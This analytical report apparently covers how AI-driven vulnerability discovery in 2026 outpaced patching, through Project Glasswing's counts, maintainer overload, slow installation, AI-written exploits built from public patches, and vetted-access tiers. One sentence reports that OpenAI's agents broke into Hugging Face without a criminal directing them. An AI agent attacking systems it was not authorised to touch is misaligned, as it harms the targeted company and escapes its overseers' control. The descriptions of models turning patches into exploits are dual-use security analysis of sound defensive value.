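| Stage | Number on 22 May |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
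| Valid | 1,587 |
| Valid and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The fairest simple comparison is 75 patches for 530 reports, or 14%, and many of those reports were only a few weeks old. Dividing 75 by all 23,019 suspected flaws gives 0.3%, but that isn't a success rate, because nobody had checked most of those flaws on the day of the count. A row can also include flaws that aren't in the row above it. Some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a check, so the 530 include flaws that only the model had rated and no human had reviewed.

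Part of the delay came before any maintainer was involved. Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed high or critical flaws, more than it had reported.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90 days its policy allowed. It was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the change by searching the code with Claude. Its reports were also adding to the work of people who already had too much to do. Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it probably understated how long the rest would take.

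In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none had a patch. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

### The count in November

Anthropic's totals for all severities can be compared over five months. The May figures for reports and patches come from its dashboard as of 22 May, and the later ones from its 2 November update.

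| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that had received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of open reports tripled. Anthropic's first reason now explains much less, because all 1,596 reports made by 22 May were more than 90 days old by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Excluding the May reports that later turned out to be duplicates would raise that maximum, but some of the patches surely belong to newer reports.

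VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes, 217, with only 15 added since early September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the numbers differ because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck also compared its 217 with all 37,966 suspected flaws. That total includes every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" the models produced, before anyone has looked at it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

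VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is also weak. In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, but VulnCheck treats the rise in duplicates from two to 1,670 as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which KIberblick thinks explains the sharp tone, though KIberblick's publisher runs its own flaw-finding service. VulnCheck's complaint about slow repair still holds, because even with the higher count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch in November.

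### The limits of human checking

Six outside security firms do most of Anthropic's triage. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 flaws had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the others were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

The firms' 94.2% confirmation rate includes bugs that someone had already reported and real bugs that the project won't fix because, for example, no attacker could normally reach the code. It therefore overstates the share of reports that give maintainers a new bug to fix. Maintainers decide whether a bug is a security problem in their own project, and they are often stricter than the firms.

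curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, is the clearest example. In May its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five findings from Mythos Preview that had arrived as "confirmed" and ended up with one low-severity flaw, as KIberblick recounts. By November he had 45 more reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could follow in public, curl rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The 11 others may be more serious, since curl asks people to file only low- and medium-severity reports in public. curl is also a small, heavily examined program, so other projects may get a better return from the same scanner.

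People use severity ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, but the ratings don't help them choose if nearly every flaw is rated high or critical. In May the reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,587 valid flaws as high or critical, so the model had overrated nearly a third of them. KIberblick cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

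In October Anthropic began letting open-source projects choose to receive flaw reports without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans, with reports that come straight from the model. Projects that opt in get reports sooner, but their maintainers must check the reports themselves. Anthropic's guide to the service, *OSS Scanner*, recommends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many can't.

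By then, according to Poireault, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. In November it counted only 3,225, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings. That suggests well over a thousand of the reports were duplicates or were later withdrawn. Anthropic could have filtered out some of these before sending them.

In a much smaller effort, KIberblick's service found 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, checked each one and sent proof with every report. KIberblick says maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. The projects received an average of eight reports each, a manageable number, so the low volume may have contributed as much to the high fix rate as the checking did.

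### Volunteers who run out of time

In spring, several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design the patches. Even when a report is correct and suggests a fix, someone has to understand the change, test it on the systems the project supports, prepare versions for older releases and tell users what to do.

Ulises Gascón helps handle security reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software. From 17 September to 6 October, the foundation's team stopped handling reports so that people could rest, and watched only for emergencies. The curl project had taken a similar break in the summer. Despite the pause, the OpenJS team published 34 vulnerability records in September, its highest monthly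 total.

There was no emergency in those three weeks, so the break seems to have done users little harm. But an ordinary report sent on the first day waited almost three weeks before anyone started on it. Paid staff covering the break might have shortened that wait, but more computing power would not have.

curl changed its rules instead. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. Public reports spare the maintainers the private correspondence and let anyone help with the fix. They also let attackers read about a flaw before the fix exists, a risk that curl evidently considers acceptable for its less serious flaws.

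### What happens when findings arrive faster than fixes

In an invented example, an organisation receives 100 findings a week, all real, and fixes 40. Its backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 720 after 12 weeks. If staff work in order of arrival, the next finding will wait 18 weeks to be fixed.

Now suppose that triage sets the limit of 40, writing a patch takes no time, and staff could install 50 fixes a week. The organisation then gives triage to a model that can check all 100 findings.

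| After 12 weeks | People do triage | A model does triage | A model does triage and installation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings received | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Waiting for triage | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked, with a fix not yet installed | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Fix installed | 480 | 600 | 1,200 |

Triage became two and a half times as fast, but the number of open flaws fell only from 720 to 600 because the backlog moved to installation. A flaw whose fix has been released but not installed could even be more dangerous than one awaiting triage, since the fix can help attackers find the flaw, while a flaw awaiting triage may still be secret.

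Automated triage helps much more if it identifies the serious flaws. If 20 of each week's 100 findings are serious, people who check 40 in order of arrival will reach about eight of them, leaving 144 serious flaws open after 12 weeks. A model that rated every finding correctly would let the staff install all 20 serious fixes first, leaving none open. But if it rated 90 of the 100 as serious, the staff would reach only about 11 of the 20 each week, leaving about 107 open after 12 weeks. For an organisation that can't install fixes any faster, accurate severity ratings are more useful than additional findings.

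The gap between reporting and patching is even wider in Anthropic's open-source work than in the invented example. Between May and November, the total number of flaws reported grew by about 149 a week, and the number patched grew by about 23. Some reports were invalid and each project has its own queue, so these totals don't show how long a flaw waits at any one project.

### From a released patch to an installed one

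Large software companies are releasing far more fixes than they used to. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). In November it fixed 1,093, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* includes 204 fixes for the Chrome browser and 318 for Atlassian's workplace software in one November list. Anthropic said in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

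Microsoft puts most of a month's Windows fixes into one update, so an office computer may need only one download and one restart whether the update covers 100 flaws or 1,000. But a larger update contains more changes that could break something, and administrators who remember the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 will want to test it on a few machines first. The machines then have to restart, which is a small annoyance on a laptop but an interruption that has to be planned on a server that handles payments.

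The larger releases from Microsoft and others are evidence that companies release more fixes, though Anthropic cited them as evidence that companies were rolling out patched software "much more quickly". They don't show whether customers install the fixes sooner, and the available figures on that are discouraging.

Organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch others, according to a study by the credit-rating company Moody's (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). By contrast, 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to data collected by the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The Moody's study used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years.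 That was before this year's flood of patches, so the study can't show whether installation has since become faster or slower.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used, which are the most urgent to fix. Even so, organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the listed flaws detected on their systems, and repairs were taking longer than before, according to Verizon findings reported in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026).

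The security company Detectify looked at 1,293 firms and found that between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). An attacker who scans these firms will therefore find mostly old flaws, many of which had a known fix before the current models existed. Firms may usually fix flaws faster than this, because the count includes only those still open.

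Governments can set patching deadlines for their own departments. In November Microsoft fixed an Outlook flaw that attackers were already using, and CISA gave federal agencies until the end of the month to install the patch (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*). That deadline, which did not apply to private companies, gave agencies 20 days, less than a quarter of the median in the Moody's study.

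### Four kinds of defender

The same finding can lead to protection within days or not at all, depending on who has to act on it.

| Defender | Who makes the fix | How it reaches the machines | Likely slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | Paid staff | Automatic download and a restart | Checking and fixing |
| Company repairing its own online service | Paid staff | The company updates its own servers | Testing |
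| Volunteer project | Unpaid maintainers | Other products adopt the new code, then their users update | Triage, then adoption by other products |
| Hospital or water utility | Usually the equipment's supplier | Local staff install it during a planned stoppage | Installation |

Premise 3 is strongest for software like Firefox. In a single release, Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had helped it find. It could do so because it employs people to fix the browser and sends updates directly to users. Some people leave the browser open for weeks and so keep running the old version, but Mozilla can remind them to restart.

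A company that runs its own service doesn't have to persuade anyone to update. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its own engineers can fix the code and deploy it. Anthropic said this kind of control was the main reason customers of Claude Security patched flaws so much faster than open-source maintainers. Such a company still has to make sure that a fix reaches every server, and OpenAI found that it had not always done so.

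A volunteer project such as FFmpeg controls its own code but not the products that contain it, so Anthropic's count of patched flaws does not measure how many people are safe.

A hospital or water utility may stay exposed to a flaw long after it is found, and even long after a patch exists. The operator often can't alter the software in a scanner or pump controller, and has to wait for the supplier before it can even plan a stoppage to install the fix. At Guo and colleagues' average of 471 days for hospital systems, a flaw found in March 2026 would stay open until the summer of 2027. Anthropic added power, water and healthcare organisations to Glasswing in June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) commits the company to moving its help from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the repaired software, the last of which matters most to these operators.

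### Organisations that postpone security

Some firms don't install fixes even when they can. Murphy and Stone, who count them among their "trailing-edge organizations", think this neglect may have been a fairly rational choice while skilled attackers were scarce. A firm that lost its customers' data rarely paid for all the harm to them, so many firms raised their security budgets only after an attack. Warning such a firm about a limited window is of little use, because the firm starts investing only after the attacks have begun.

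The WannaCry attack of 2017 is an example of the harm caused by delay in installing a patch. Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw two months earlier, but the malicious program still spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, locked their files and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, alerted its staff and finished patching within days, except for one old web application that they overlooked. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

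Equifax had relied on employees to know which software ran on which system. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate inventory, but the company had not acted on it. A faster patch from the makers of Struts would not have prevented the theft. An AI agent that searched the company's network for old copies of Struts might have prevented it, but only if someone had given it access to every system, including the forgotten one.

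*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies small firms, open-source projects, and utilities with old control systems as the parts of the US economy that most need help, and recommends that Congress pay for some of it. It predicts "severe vulnerability" until organisations have AI-based defences fully in place, and notes that the best results so far have come from pilot projects and controlled settings. On this account, the organisations that are slowest to repair flaws will also be the last to get the tools that could speed up their repairs.

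### Protection without a patch

An organisation that can't install a fix soon can still use compensating controls, as the August letter recommends. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. These measures also work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

Network separation restricts which machines can communicate. WannaCry spread from one computer to the next, so a barrier between departments would have confined it to fewer computers. A hospital might have 200 scanners that it can't patch. If the scanners can exchange data with only one server, an attacker elsewhere in the building has to take over that server to reach them. The hospital can then concentrate on keeping one ordinary machine up to date. Separation helps much less for a service, such as a website, that has to accept connections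 from the public.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. An attacker who takes over a receptionist's account can then see the appointment book but not the payroll. Murphy and Stone list needlessly broad permissions among the common failings behind successful attacks. But the operating system has to enforce these limits. Of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, 535 would let an attacker with some access to a machine gain more, according to Krebs. On a computer without those fixes, the receptionist's account may be enough to take over the whole machine.

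Some flaws are easy to guard against without installing the update. The Outlook flaw could make a victim's computer connect to an attacker's server and send it login information. A firewall that blocked such outgoing connections would stop the leak to outside servers. Someone has to know about the flaw and write the firewall rule, but that takes much less time than updating every computer in a large organisation.

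The barriers also run software that needs patching. Palo Alto Networks, a major maker of firewalls, included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release this spring. CESNET's November list also has fixes for Citrix's NetScaler Gateway, which controls remote access to company networks. An operator that puts its old equipment behind such a device has far fewer machines to patch urgently, but it must patch the device itself promptly.

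## What published fixes give attackers, and what recorded attacks show

A fix protects the machines that install it but can put the others at greater risk, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what the maintainers changed. The FFmpeg patch, for example, shows where the mistake was and which slice number triggers it. Every copy without the patch still has the flaw.

### Why more fixes can bring more attacks for a time

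In an invented example, 10,000 machines share a flaw, and attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering it independently. If the maintainers publish a fix, attackers have a 50% chance of using it to build an exploit within a month, when 4,000 machines still lack the fix. After five years, attackers certainly have an exploit, but only 500 machines still lack the fix. The table shows the average number of machines at risk, which is the number of unpatched machines multiplied by the chance that attackers have an exploit.

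| Time | Nobody publishes a fix | The maintainers publish a fix |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | 200 | 2,000 |
| After five years | 7,000 | 500 |

Publishing the fix makes the risk ten times as high after one month but one-fourteenth as high after five years. The maintainers should still publish it, although doing so protects other owners while putting those who are slow to install it at greater risk.

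AI makes both choices riskier. If AI raised attackers' chance of finding the flaw themselves to 20% a month, keeping quiet would put 2,000 machines at risk after one month, as many as publishing did before. If it also made an exploit certain within a month of the fix, publishing would put 4,000 at risk. The maintainers can do little to lower that number, because it depends on how quickly owners install the fix or otherwise protect their machines.

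A large number of fixes also gives attackers more flaws to choose from, so they can concentrate on the few that are easy to exploit. Carlini and colleagues therefore warned in April that more disclosures would mean more attempts to attack systems before their owners had updated them.

In Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, the extra disclosures by large US firms did not visibly help attackers. But these firms are among the best able to deliver updates, so the result may not hold for a volunteer project or a maker of cheap routers.

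### Exploits built from public patches

Carlini and colleagues tested how well Mythos Preview could use published fixes. They gave it a list of 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel, all from 2024 and 2025, and asked it to pick out those an attacker might be able to exploit. It chose 40. They then asked it to turn each into an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded.

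Carlini and colleagues describe two of these exploits in detail. The model started from the flaw's public identifier and a reference to the patch, and worked without help. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other, which had to combine two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They say a skilled researcher would historically have needed days or weeks to do this for a single flaw.

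These exploits alone wouldn't let an attacker break into a company, because they only work for someone who can already run programs on the machine, for example with an employee's stolen password. The two published exploits also need a permission that most well-secured machines turn off. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but it failed to exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code.

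The patches were more than a year old, so the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. That is less of a concern in Anthropic's June test with Firefox, which used recent patches. Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of those 18 patches. The two tests suggest that a capable model can turn a sizeable minority of patches for well-protected software into attacks, at a cost many criminals could afford.

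Keeping source code private used to make this work much slower, because an attacker had to compare compiled programs, which are very hard for people to read. Mythos Preview can turn a compiled program back into plausible source code. Carlini and colleagues used this ability to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and it would presumably also help someone understand a closed-source patch.

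### When a rumour is enough

Attackers may not have to wait for the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August 2026 report by Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy's AI agents found an exploit for an undisclosed flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", and could have found it well before the public patch.

A hint about where a flaw is leaves an attacker much less code to search. When Anthropic searched FFmpeg, it had to spread its runs across the whole program. An attacker who hears that a project is about to fix something in its login code can point every run at that code. If the hint narrows the search from 500 files to five, the same budget pays for 100 times as many attempts at each file. The attacker also knows there is something to find, which is a reason to keep trying after the first failures.

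This is a single case, and Madhavapeddy is an expert who knew what a plausible flaw would look like. The report is still believable because it resembles the FFmpeg case, in which a researcher who knew the flaw existed rediscovered it cheaply.

If hints are this useful, they weaken embargoes, which are agreements to keep a flaw secret until a set date while several parties prepare fixes. A serious flaw in an open-source library may affect dozens of companies that use the library in their products. Each person who hears about the flaw could reveal a hint, and even announcing that an important update is coming next Tuesday gives attackers one. The software developer Simon Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, thinks open-source projects will need new procedures.

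Staggered releases have the same problem. The FFmpeg patch reached one version about seven weeks before another, and in that time anyone who read the project's public log could have looked for the same mistake in the unpatched version. The delay did little harm because the flaw was so hard to exploit, but with a more serious flaw, attackers could have had a working exploit weeks before some users had a fix.

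Projects could tell fewer people about a flaw before release, finish fixes sooner and release them for every version on the same day. All of these have drawbacks. A company that learns of a flaw only on release day has no fix ready for its own customers, and a hurried patch is more likely to break something. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy also suggests blocking attacks in the network while users update, as some companies that deliver websites already do.

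Secrecy still protects a flaw that nobody has mentioned, because an attacker without a hint has to search everything. But Silvanovich argued that withholding details is pointless once a patch is out, and Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that secrecy can fail earlier, as soon as outsiders learn roughly where to look.

### Attackers who use AI on published flaws

In November 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had seen using AI to go from patch to attack without human help. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes the tool, which its operator called exploit_agent. The tool compared the code of popular web applications before and after each announced patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. It used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers.

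Google's researchers found the tool on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server also held stolen data, programs for guessing passwords, and programs for removing rival attackers' back doors. Notes in the settings were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google had said only two months earlier that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

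The discovery shows that somebody built and used such a tool, but it is weaker evidence that the tool worked well. The operator could have stolen the data by guessing passwords, and a note in the settings called exploit_agent a "pilot". Web application flaws are also often easy to exploit, so the operator may not have needed a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

The attacks on PaperCut's print-management servers did more measurable damage. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in the servers in late August, before PaperCut disclosed them. Within a day of the disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, according to Riley, a separate campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations. At one of them, the attackers took just minutes to take over the account that controls the whole network.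 The disclosure seems to have let many more attackers exploit the flaws.

Google's earlier reports suggest that attackers' use of AI has developed quickly. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to study targets, deceive people and write malicious programs faster. The next edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in May, described "industrial-scale" use. According to clawdbytes's (2026) summary of that edition, the hacking group APT45 had sent models thousands of prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them.

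The May findings also included the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers. The criminals intended to use it on a large scale, but their own errors probably interfered with the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company's discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack.

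In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, showing that AI could attack a real company outside a benchmark. No criminal was directing the agents, so the incident is evidence of what agents can do rather than of how attackers use them.

### Old methods at greater speed

Most recorded attacks follow a familiar pattern. Google says that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that attackers still log in with stolen credentials or look for unpatched systems. It considers speed and scale the new problem.

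Many attackers have taken their AI tools from defenders. Several open-source programs use AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of these programs, ARTEX, since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals, energy companies and others. Such tools can exploit simple flaws and change their approach when something fails, but they leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect than a careful human attacker.

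Attacks that use AI often still need a person. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker in Zhuhai, China, whose agent used DeepSeek, an open-weight model, to study targets and list their possible flaws. The automated attack stalled when the targets required a login. The attacker then continued by hand, using the agent's findings, and stole data. In 2025, Guo and colleagues had predicted this mix of AI and human work.

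AI also produces many exploits that fail. According to Markovic, Google complains of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". These waste attackers' time, but also that of defenders, who have to find out which published exploits are dangerous before deciding what to patch first.

For many organisations, the most useful defences against AI-assisted attacks are still installing updates promptly and protecting logins well. An organisation that neglects them may now have days rather than months before an attacker notices.

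### How quickly attacks follow a fix

Mandiant, the Google company that investigates break-ins, produces the best-known series on the speed of attacks. It measures the time from a flaw's patch to its first known exploitation, so a negative number means attackers used the flaw before the patch existed. xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) compiles the yearly figures.

| Year of the flaws | Days from patch to exploitation |
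|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

AI can't explain most of the fall. The figure has dropped by 70 days since 2018–19, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023, when language models were of little use for writing exploits. The cases that push the figure below zero are zero-days, which attackers exploited before a patch existed, so they can't have copied the patch. Only the earlier, positive figures give an idea of how long attackers used to take to turn a patch into an attack.

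The kind of average matters too. xm4ch1ne describes the figures as medians, while a reader on Schneier's blog quotes the latest one as a mean. Suppose attackers first used four flaws 2, 3, 5 and 10 days after their patches, and a fifth 60 days before its patch. The median would be 3 days but the mean would be −8 days, even though a quick administrator could have installed four of the five patches before the attacks.

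*AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) cites Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for a median time of under 24 hours from a flaw's discovery to its weaponisation (the building of a working attack). Blake also describes the figure as the time to "active exploitation", which would mean using that attack on a victim and normally comes later.

The starting point is just as unclear, because Blake doesn't say whose discovery counts. If it is the public's, the figure is a reason to install patches within hours. If it is the attacker's, the figure shows that attackers write exploits quickly, but not how fast they use patches. It can hardly be that of a researcher who first finds a flaw and reports it privately, since attackers would then have to learn of half of these flaws almost at once. Microsoft also starts counting from a different event than Mandiant does,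 so their figures don't form a single trend.

In February 2026 BeyondTrust, which makes software for controlling computers remotely, disclosed a flaw that an AI agent from Hacktron had found. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that one group of attackers exploited it within four days and five more within a week. The discovery let BeyondTrust fix the flaw, but it also led attackers to it. They may not have needed AI to exploit it, because the flaw let anyone send commands to the system without logging in.

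In the Moody's study, organisations typically took 87 days to patch flaws under attack, already far longer than the attackers' four days. If AI cut the attackers' time to one day, it would matter a great deal to a company that updates its servers every two days, but very little to one that takes three months.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

Until the end of 2025, there was little sign that AI had increased the number of zero-days attackers exploited. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and described this level as fairly stable.

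The 2026 data look different. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. The monthly averages below come from the totals Markovic reports.

| Measure | 2025, per month | January to August 2026, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
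| Exploited zero-days | 8 | 11 |

The number of exploited flaws rose by two-thirds, and the number of high-risk ones quadrupled. But much of the increase in zero-days came in August, when Google counted 22. The average over eight months was 11 a month, or about 88 in all, so the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly more than in 2025.

Google suggests that most of the growth in exploitation came from N-days, perhaps because attackers find it more efficient to analyse patches with AI than to look for new flaws. But if its totals include zero-days, attackers went from exploiting about three N-days a month in 2025 to between six and seven a month in 2026, a rise that accounts for only about half of the total increase.

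Attackers may also have exploited more flaws because there were more to exploit. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year. At that rate, January's disclosures would lead to about 12 exploited flaws and August's to about 25, even if attackers had no better tools than before. AI would still be partly responsible, because defenders used it to find so many flaws.

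The flaws that AI finds also seem to be unusually useful to attackers. According to Markovic, half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered would let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this largely to researchers pointing their agents at important systems. Attackers can therefore learn from the resulting fixes about some of the most valuable targets.

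Most flaws are never exploited. Attackers are known to have exploited one in 431 (0.23%), although the true share must be higher because nobody detects every attack. An organisation that could identify those few in advance would have very little urgent patching to do. Organisations usually can't, so they have to treat many harmless flaws as urgent.

Exploits are also only one way into a network. In Mandiant's latest annual survey of break-ins, they were the most common way in for the sixth year running but accounted for only 32% of intrusions, according to Analytics Drift. The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password or a deceived employee, and did not depend on how quickly attackers can turn a patch into an exploit, with or without AI.

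### What the attack data miss

Researchers can study only the attacks they detect, and they detected some of the most informative ones because the attackers were careless. Google found exploit_agent on an open server. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, was able to study a campaign because the AI agent had made its operator's files public. That campaign used the same software as the Zhuhai attacker's and may be the same campaign. A government agency that used AI carefully would probably not appear in these reports, so they may show what average attackers can do and understate what the best can do.

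It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. A working exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so Google can often offer only its judgment. It is similarly hard to count the flaws that defenders find with AI. Public records have no standard label for them, and companies that run online services often fix such flaws without publishing a record. Google's comparison of AI-found flaws with others therefore leaves out many that AI found.

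Most of the data come from companies that sell protection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which presents the November findings, also promotes Google's AI security product. That calls for more caution about the title than about the findings, because Google also reports facts that don't help it sell anything, such as the noisy tools, the failed exploits and the tiny share of flaws that attackers use.

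*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted in February that evidence on the risks of AI is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Attack data are delayed because a zero-day is counted only when somebody notices it, which may be months after attackers began to use it. Attackers also had only a few days to exploit flaws disclosed in late August before Google's data ended. Both effects make the most recent figures too low.

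The delay matters most for the evidence that attacks have changed little. The stable zero-day counts end in December 2025, before Anthropic announced even the capability gap in Opus 4.6. They show that earlier models did not cause a surge in zero-day attacks, but they don't cover the effects of the 2026 models.

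## How long restricted access keeps capable models from attackers

Defenders can have a head start even when a model is as useful for attack as for defense, because attackers still have to get access to it. Anthropic relied on this delay in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model, either by getting past a company's vetting and filters or by downloading an open-weight model that has neither.

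### Who gets which model

Under vetted access, a developer releases a model, or a less restricted form of it, only to defenders it has approved. Project Glasswing began on 7 April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also included more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic, many of the partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks, so their head start began before the announcement.

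In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security standards first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

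Since October, Anthropic has offered its strongest models through three tiers of vetted access, which it describes in *Cyber Verification Program*. Glasswing's members are moving to the highest tier.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious programs, responding to break-ins, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
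| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | Up to 25 |

A volunteer maintainer with a paid account can apply for Defense Access by showing a passport or similar document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If approved, they can use Mythos 5.2 with fewer restrictions, whereas in April only about 50 organisations could use any Mythos model. Red Team Access is much harder to get because applicants must run background checks on staff and provide evidence of their expertise, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

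OpenAI announced its plan for trusted access in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), after its models' success rate on hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. It has generally released its main models to the public and reserved special versions for approved defenders. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, two weeks after GPT-5.5's public release.

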